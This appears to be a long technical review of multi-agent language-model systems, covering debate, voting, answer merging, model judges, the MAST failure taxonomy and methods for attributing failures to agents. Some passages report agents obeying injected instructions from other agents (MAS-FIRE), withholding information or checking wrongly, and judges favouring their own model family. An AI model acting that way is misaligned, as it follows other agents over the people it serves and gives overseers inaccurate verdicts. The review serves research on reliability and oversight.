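*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual form of debate. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and writes an updated one. In one example, two copies had to count the gems in a chest containing 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy reached 225 by guessing, while the other correctly calculated 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

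Three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds got 81.8 percent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0 percent for a majority vote and 67.0 percent for one copy. On school mathematics, debate scored 85.0 percent, voting 81.0 and one copy 77.0, but the margins of error were about 4 points, so debate's lead over voting is uncertain. Debate also used at least twice as many model calls as the vote. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote could not have done.

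Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of the benefit comes from the discussion. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the team compared a vote on their first answers with the result after debate. These are the averages over seven tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
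| Best form of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |

With Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from arithmetic. Voting scored 99 percent on that test, while debate scored 76 percent after two rounds and 67 percent after five. On the other six tests, the same form of debate averaged 73.4 percent and voting averaged 73.2 percent. With Llama, voting still led by about 2 points when arithmetic was excluded. The results are stronger evidence that voting does as well as debate for less money than they are that debate usually does harm.

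Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief consists of counts. Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. Each answer it reads from a peer adds one count. If its peers are also right 60 percent of the time, its belief rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4. Its expected new belief is

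0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, so in this model a debate can move an agent towards or away from the truth but doesn't make agents more accurate on average. Voting does make the group more accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time. If a debate brought all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the group would be right only 60 percent of the time.

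In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round. But the count model assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one, which rules out the main reason for having a debate. It can't account for the agent that changed its answer about the gems after reading a better solution.

Choi and colleagues also tested giving right answers an advantage. When agents kept any right answer they had given, Qwen's average rose to about 83 percent, but a real system can't do this because it would have to know the answers already. Steering agents towards the previous round's majority was practical, but gave only about 76 percent, slightly less than the plain vote.

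### When debate helps

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a result more favourable to debate, a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. Their model treats debate as a way for agents to infer the concepts behind a question. The two proofs are compatible because they start from different assumptions, so experiments are needed to show which assumptions fit a particular task.

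*When Debate Helps* (2026) sets out two practical conditions. Some agent has to propose the right answer, and the final step has to identify it by checking the answers instead of counting votes. If one agent in five solves an equation correctly, a vote will reject its answer, but substituting each answer into the equation will show which one is correct.

Debate is also more useful when the agents have different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), discussion improved predictions when the agents had different evidence, and did little when they all had the same evidence. Only one of the refund workers has seen the delivery date, so debate is more useful for them than for three copies of a model that have all read the same message.

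An agent can also bring false information to the discussion. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with a vote among agents that had received the same mix of true and false information. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on an ethics test it was 7 to 12 points worse because that agent persuaded some of the others. Debate was better only when most of the agents were misinformed and the rest could correct them. On some questions, true information spread more easily than false information. In one test, one well-informed agent brought at least 48 percent of the benefit of three, while one misinformed agent did at most 28 percent of the damage of three.

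A system usually can't tell whether an agent that disagrees has better or worse information. Requiring each agent to cite its source should help, since "the orders table shows delivery 27 days ago" is easier to check than "the refund is due".

Some of debate's apparent benefit comes from a second try. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) let three models revise their own answers without seeing other models' answers. On a set of hard exam questions, all three did at least as well this way as with debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. Both studies used open models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

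In another kind of debate, two models argue for assigned sides and a judge decides between them. Safety researchers hope that this will let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges picked the true statement from a pair 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. By design, about half the judges had started with a false belief about the topic. Hearing from one adviser who argued for a single side did not help. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but the judges were still right only a little more often than chance.

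Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though the fall could be due to chance. A weighted vote worked best for panels of people, raising their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When similar models discussed their verdicts, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

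### Merging several answers

An aggregator writes a new answer using all the models' drafts. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, where each model reads all the answers from the previous layer. Using only open models, their system scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4 Omni.

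Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models was responsible. They gave the same aggregator either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2. WizardLM-2 alone scored 53.1 percent, the mixture scored 59.1, and the six merged WizardLM-2 answers scored 65.7. Merging answers helped, but including weaker models lowered the score more than their variety raised it. In a test on predicting what short programs do, the quality of the merged answers had about three times as much effect as their diversity.

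The mixture won narrowly in one set-up, where questions came from three subjects and each model was good at a different one. The best mixture averaged 60.0 percent, while repeated answers from the best overall model averaged 59.7. But using the right specialist for each subject gave 62.7, so a router that can recognise the subject would be a better choice than a mixture.

More recent evidence supports mixing models when they are about equally good. Josef Chen tested six models of similar accuracy and found that combining answers from different models beat combining repeated answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points depending on how he split the questions, and on competition mathematics it was too small to be sure of. When the models are not similar in accuracy, a mixture can do worse than its best member, as in the Conductor experiments.

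### Models as judges

AlpacaEval 2.0 relies on a judge, a version of GPT-4 that compares each answer with a reference answer. The judge's mistakes can distort the scores. Suppose a judge accepts only answers that match its own. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 questions, of which the judge gets 800 right. When the judge and the model being judged both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as models did on the first leaderboard that Kim, Garg and colleagues studied.

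| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 100 |
| Questions that the judge also gets wrong | 150 | 80 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 90 | 48 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 50 | 120 |
| True accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 74% | 83% |

Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In the example, the weak model also accepts nearly half of the strong model's errors, which makes it a poor overseer. A judge that can follow the reasoning or run a test should do better than one that only compares answers.

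A judge may also rate its own family's answers higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use tasks with checkable answers to separate answer quality from favouritism, and some judges still favour their own family. Choosing a reviewer from another family, as HydraFusion does, should reduce this bias.

Other biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers, don't depend on who wrote them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two older judges and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The older judges often changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped, but the 2026 judges hardly ever did.

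Length can also sway a judge. Earlier judges favoured long answers more than people do, but another judge might mark an answer down for padding. Padding only the worse answer would not reveal this second bias, so Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one.

The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges, so companies may soon use them for many more decisions. But all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. A shop using such a model to choose between replies to angry customers should first test how tone affects its choices.

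### Voting claim by claim

Many answers contain several connected claims, and a vote on each claim can produce a contradiction even if every voter is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a court that must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
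| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An aggregator that kept the most common version of each claim could make the same mistake. It might tell a customer that her headphones are faulty, that she is within the refund period, and that no refund is due.

List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give a consistent and complete result if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, treats all voters equally, and decides each claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim. A system has to give up one of these conditions, for example by voting on the reasons and deriving the conclusion from them, or by voting only on the conclusion.

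The better choice depends on which error is worse. Suppose three independent models are each right 80 percent of the time about whether the headphones are faulty, and 80 percent of the time about whether the customer is within the refund period. If both conditions hold, voting on the reasons grants the refund 80 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 70 percent. If only one holds, voting on the reasons correctly refuses the refund 91 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 93 percent. A shop that worries more about refusing good claims than granting bad ones should vote on the reasons.

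### Disagreements a person should see

A merged answer can also hide the conflict. Suppose the aggregator receives "no refund, five weeks have passed" and "refund due, delivered 27 days ago", and writes that the customer "may not qualify under the standard policy". An employee who reads only that sentence doesn't know that the case depends on one date, which would take a minute to look up.

Minority answers are often worth considering. In the study of Colombian law, the vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent. On about one question in seven, the vote was wrong but at least one model had the right answer. A lawyer who saw that the models disagreed could check the statute.

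Referring every split to a person would be expensive, and it wouldn't catch every error. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items in the main test, so a person would have had to settle the other 681. Twenty-nine of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, and a person would not have reviewed them. That test deliberately included many ambiguous sentences, so ordinary work should produce fewer splits. A company could limit referrals to disagreements that would change an action, such as whether to pay, and ignore differences in wording.

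Some products, such as Chatbot Arena and RouteJudge, show users two models' answers side by side. This is not enough on its own for a shop or law firm, because the one sentence on which two long answers differ can be hard to find. A single answer that marks the disputed claim and shows each model's version and source would be more useful. The aggregator could prepare this summary, but the original answers should stay one click away in case the summary leaves out a disagreement.

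## How multi-agent systems fail: the MAST traces and the search for the responsible agent

Teams of agents also fail without any disagreement to warn that something may be wrong, because one agent makes a mistake and the others accept it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems. The systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 percent of their tasks. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents acting as programmers, reviewers and managers. HyperAgent repairs code, AppWorld operates simulated everyday apps, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. The study used AG2 mainly for mathematics problems.

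### How the team labelled the failures

Six experts read 150 traces without a preset list of failures to look for, then grouped the failures they found into 14 types. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, named the list MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy.

Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately to test whether the definitions were clear. They took five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the end, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance:

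κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators would agree on 60 percent of labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on about 95 percent. These annotators had spent about ten hours resolving their differences, so people who had only read the definitions would probably agree less. On two systems that were not used to write the definitions, kappa was 0.79.

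OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a comparison with the experts, it missed 23 percent of the failures they had found, and about 17 percent of the failures it reported were wrong. The percentages below are therefore approximate. They are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several.

| Group | Share | Failures in the group |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%), ignoring the assigned role (1.5%) |
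| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for missing information (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The group names suggest causes that a trace can't always establish. When an agent ignores the task's requirements, MAST classifies the failure under system design, although Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that a vague user request or a weak model could also cause it.

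### Three failures from the traces

In one AG2 trace, an assistant was given a problem about ribbon and gift bows without the quantities needed to solve it. It correctly replied that it needed more information. The other agent answered, "Continue. Please keep solving the problem until you need to query", and repeated this message each time the assistant explained. The agents had no way to end a conversation about an impossible problem.

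In one AppWorld trace, a supervisor agent had to log in to an app for the user. The phone agent had information about the username format the app required but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not ask for it. The logins failed repeatedly, and the task failed.

In the third example, the agents failed to check an answer. A pupil has eight known quiz scores and one forgotten score, and the average is 70. The assistant counted ten quizzes instead of nine and concluded that the forgotten score was 130, when the right answer is 60. None of the listed scores was above 100, so 130 should have looked suspicious, but neither agent questioned it.

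### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems, first by rewriting the agents' instructions. In AG2, they told the assistant to verify its solution and to answer "None" if a problem lacked data, which would have ended the conversation about the ribbon. In ChatDev, they allowed only higher-ranking agents to end a discussion.

They also tried new team structures. AG2 got a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. ChatDev revised its work until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved it, up to a maximum number of rounds.

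| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 (%) | AG2 with GPT-4o (%) | ChatDev, 32 programs (%) | ChatDev, HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 | 84.25 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| New instructions | 89.75 | 89.00 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| New structure | 85.50 | 88.83 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

The largest gain, 15.6 points, represents only five more working programs out of 32 (13 instead of 8), so chance may explain part of it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, ChatDev had little room to improve. The AG2 results are more reliable because the team repeated each test six times on 200 problems. In those tests, better instructions did at least as well as adding a verifier and other specialists, and with GPT-4 the gain from the added agents was small enough to be chance.

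ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 programs after the best repair. Cemri and colleagues conclude that isolated fixes are not enough and that reliable teams need stronger checking and better ways to communicate, but they have not shown that such a redesign would work.

### Teams of copies and teams of different models

Every set-up in the MAST collection ran on a single model, with, for example, one copy as the programmer and another as the reviewer. Design failures, such as a workflow with no rule for stopping, should carry over to pools of different models because they don't depend on which models run the workflow. Verification might improve if the reviewer model comes from another company, although correlated errors limit the benefit.

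Misalignment could get worse, because models differ in how readily they obey each other. *MAS-FIRE*, a study summarised by Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, deliberately introduced faults into three systems. One fault was an instruction to accept another agent's instructions without question. The systems' robustness score was 6.3 percent with GPT-5 and 70.6 percent with the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. If so, replacing one model in a team with a more obedient one could remove a safeguard that nobody had designed or written down.

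### How small errors add up

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and if the errors are independent and no later step catches them, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that takes ten steps, but a team can also lose information between steps. Suppose ten agents each do one step with 98 percent reliability, and each of the nine handoffs between them preserves the necessary information 98 percent of the time. The task then succeeds with probability 0.98<sup>19</sup>, or 68 percent, compared with 82 percent for the single agent.

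Checks reduce the loss. If a check after each step catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance of success becomes

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 60 percent of the time. A check that catches half the errors raises that to 78 percent, and one that catches 80 percent of them raises it to 90 percent.

Real errors are not independent. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with no errors, and the other half are hard, with a 90 percent success rate per step. The average success rate per step is still 95 percent, but 67 percent of ten-step tasks succeed, because the errors are concentrated in the hard ones. Some errors also do no harm. In the MAST traces, a wrong check occurred in 20 percent of ChatDev's successful runs and in 25 percent of its failed ones.

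### Errors with and without a coordinator

The scaling study by Kim and colleagues also measured what a coordinator adds. It tested up to nine models on six benchmarks in five arrangements. In the independent teams, agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed the results. The other two team designs let agents talk to each other, one with an orchestrator and one without.

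| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Orchestrator and workers (%) | Independent agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 31.9 | about 21 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | about 56 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Financial analysis benefits from multiple agents because they can work on different sources at once. One looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to search one source after another and covered less.

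The planning tasks involve little work that can be divided among agents. To make a wall block in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the block. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three.

The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator, relative to 1 for a single agent. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. On four of the benchmarks, for example, independent agents failed on an average of 63 percent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4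 percent, a ratio of 1.18.

An orchestrator did better than independent agents on five of the six benchmarks, so central review probably catches some mistakes. But it added 285 percent overhead, compared with 58 percent for independent agents. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for the other factors, such as efficiency.

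*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents on building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Beyond that size, both total token use and use per agent rose.

### Who made the decisive mistake?

Before engineers can repair a failed team of agents, they have to know which agent went wrong and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work this out. Their data set, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program generated 126 of the systems, each a team of GPT-4o agents built for one question. The other was Magentic-One, whose runs are much longer.

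The researchers looked for the decisive error in each run. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup> be the run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The action was a decisive error if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0.

If a run had several decisive errors, the earliest one counted. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, just under half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their judgments and settled those by discussion.

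A model then had to find the same agent and step. In one method it read the whole log at once. In another it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. The third method was a binary search, in which the model repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are GPT-4o's averages over both kinds of system, with and without access to the right answer to the task:

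| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random choice | 20.6 | 11.6 |

The study's abstract attributes both the 53.5 and 14.2 percent figures to "the best method", but they belong to different methods. The methods were barely better than guessing at finding the right step, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Across all the Magentic-One runs, however, each method correctly identified the agent that was most often at fault. A company can use that result to decide which agent to improve, but not to explain to a particular customer why her refund was refused.

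### Progress in 2026

Newer methods and models do much better on Who&When. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter called DuoTrace on successful runs to learn what ordinary steps look like. In a failed run, DuoTrace picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps. A language model then reads only those steps and the ones that led to or followed from them.

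*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current commercial models without a filter. The table compares the results. The tests used different prompts and covered different runs, so small gaps between the results mean little.

| Method or model | Short logs: agent (%) | Short logs: step (%) | Long logs: agent (%) | Long logs: step (%) |
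|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Best method with DuoTrace | 72.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Opus 5 can usually name the agent responsible for a failure in a long run, but it finds the step where the error occurred only about a third of the time. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test of 28 runs, so Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 differ by a single run on steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which models how an error spreads from step to step, also reports better results for steps, though still well below those for agents.

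The internal activations of small models may contain more information about a failure than the models' answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6 percent of short logs, while the model itself, reading step by step, identified it in 12.7 percent. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled runs and could have learned where the labelled mistakes tend to occur.

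The labels are also open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts judged every step of 289 failed runs. In up to about 60 percent of cases, the experts differed on which step caused the failure. For instance, one may expect the team to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. When models were asked for several answers instead of one, their answers matched the range of expert opinion well. The paper argues that models do poorly on Who&When because it has a single official answer. That probably explains part of the problem, since a model can name a sensible step and get no credit. The paper proposes ranking steps by how many experts blame them, so that an engineer starts with the least disputed fault.

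### What a trace has to contain

Who&When's logs leave out much of what the agents read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed because of these omissions. Outputs alone don't show whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it, as with the changed deadline in the shared memory.

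Chen and colleagues built a collection of 220 failed runs with complete records, called TraceElephant, and then took parts of the records away:

| What the trace contains | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No system design or agent configuration | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs to the agents | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |

A complete trace in this collection records:

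- the exact text each agent received at each step, including the earlier messages that the program selected for it
- the agent's output
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and whether it succeeded
- each agent's instructions and tools
- the code and design of the system that connected the agents.

A system that uses different models must also record which model and version answered each call, along with any router decision or fallback. Otherwise a company using Fable through the API could blame Fable for a mistake that Opus made.

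Step accuracy also rose, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, when the investigating model could restart a run from a suspected step and test what would have happened otherwise. Mistakes near the start remained the hardest to find in Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8 percent for the first third of a run and 52 percent for the last. This matters because early planning mistakes can affect the rest of the run.

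Even a complete record can lead to the wrong conclusion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, which may only be where an earlier problem became apparent. It recommends looking for the earliest failure for which the trace provides evidence.

Storing everything the shop's agents read puts customers' privacy at risk, because every trace may contain a customer's address and complaints, and more employees may be able to see them. The shop could restrict access to the full traces and delete them after a few weeks, keeping only the record of which agent, model and source produced each decision.

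### Faults that belong to a handoff

In the refund example, the orchestrator left the delivery date out of its instruction, the policy worker did not request it, and no agent passed on to the policy worker what the database worker had found. Correcting any one of these omissions would have prevented the wrong refusal. Under the Who&When definition, the orchestrator is to blame because its mistake came first.

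TraceElephant's rule can give a different answer because it assigns responsibility to the point at which the failure became inevitable. Suppose the shop had a reviewer whose job was to check refusals against the orders table, and the reviewer approved this one. The reviewer would be responsible, because the team could still have recovered before that approval. In and colleagues would accept several answers. All three approaches are reasonable, and the choice depends on what the shop wants to repair.

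Naming one agent as responsible can lead to a poor fix. If the shop only tells the policy worker to be more careful, that worker will still lack the delivery date. A better fix changes the handoff, for example by having the program reject any refund question that doesn't include the delivery date and its source.

One HyperAgent trace shows how an ambiguous message can cause the fault. An executor agent produced test output and noted that it was only an example. The planner thanked it for running the test and went on as if the code had passed. The executor's note was accurate, and the planner's reply would have been appropriate for a real result. A separate message field for whether the test had run would have prevented the misunderstanding.

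Agents may also fail after receiving all the facts they need. Meiklejohn describes *Silo-Bench*, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information needed for an answer. The agents exchanged information with the right partners but often failed to combine it correctly. An investigator should therefore check separately whether a fact was sent, whether it arrived, and whether the receiving agent used it.

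### When the models come from different companies

If the shop's orchestrator comes from OpenAI, its policy worker from Google and its database worker from Anthropic, each supplier only has records of calls to its own model. The shop chose the models, wrote the instructions and can record the handoffs, so in practice it is best placed to answer to the customer. Contracts and the law may divide the costs differently.

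Full traces let the shop decide whether a supplier has anything to fix. If the delivery date was missing from the policy worker's input, the shop has to fix its own handoff. If the worker received the right date and still refused, the shop can send the supplier the exact input. Because models answer partly at random, the shop and the supplier should run that input many times. An error in 19 of 20 runs points to a lasting weakness in the model, while an error in one of 20 suggests the shop needs a check.

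A company that buys a finished multi-agent system may be unable to do any of this. Sakana does not show Fugu's customers which models worked on a request. Cemri and colleagues had a similar problem with Manus, a commercial assistant. They tested its programs and found that 60 percent were correct, but they could not label its failures because they did not have its full traces or know which model it used. A buyer could ask for a contract that gives the buyer or an independent investigator the full trace after a serious mistake.

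Agents owned by different companies can also call each other directly, for example through A2A. Each company may then hold only part of the trace. They would need a shared task identifier to join the parts, and an agreement about who may read the combined trace.

### Do stronger models make these failures disappear?

MAST can't show whether better models have stopped making these mistakes, because its traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models from before 2026. It does compare two open models of very different ability, CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion). The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that contained each failure.

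| Failure | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting from the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Losing earlier conversation | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Repeating finished steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Stopping too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

The stronger model almost eliminated some failures, but others depended on the system. With the same Qwen model, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 runs and MetaGPT in 3. In MetaGPT, the stronger model more often stopped too early than the weaker one.

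Evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. AgentOrch supports the reply, since newer models lose much less accuracy by planning in advance. The attribution tests also support it, since Opus 5 named the right agent far more often than GPT-4o had. But Cursor's redesigned swarm had far fewer merge conflicts than the old one with the same model, so the design caused that improvement. The MAS-FIRE result suggests that a more capable model can even be easier to mislead if being more capable includes obeying instructions more strictly.

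Stronger models will probably remove most failures of memory, arithmetic and attention. They should also request missing information more often. A stronger policy worker might detect that it needs the delivery date, but it can get the date only if the system allows the request and another agent can answer it.

They may also make some teams unnecessary, since Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent does well enough. A company that goes back to one agent avoids handoff errors. Teams that exist for another reason, such as keeping the payment tool away from the agent that reads customers' emails, will still need well-designed handoffs and complete traces.
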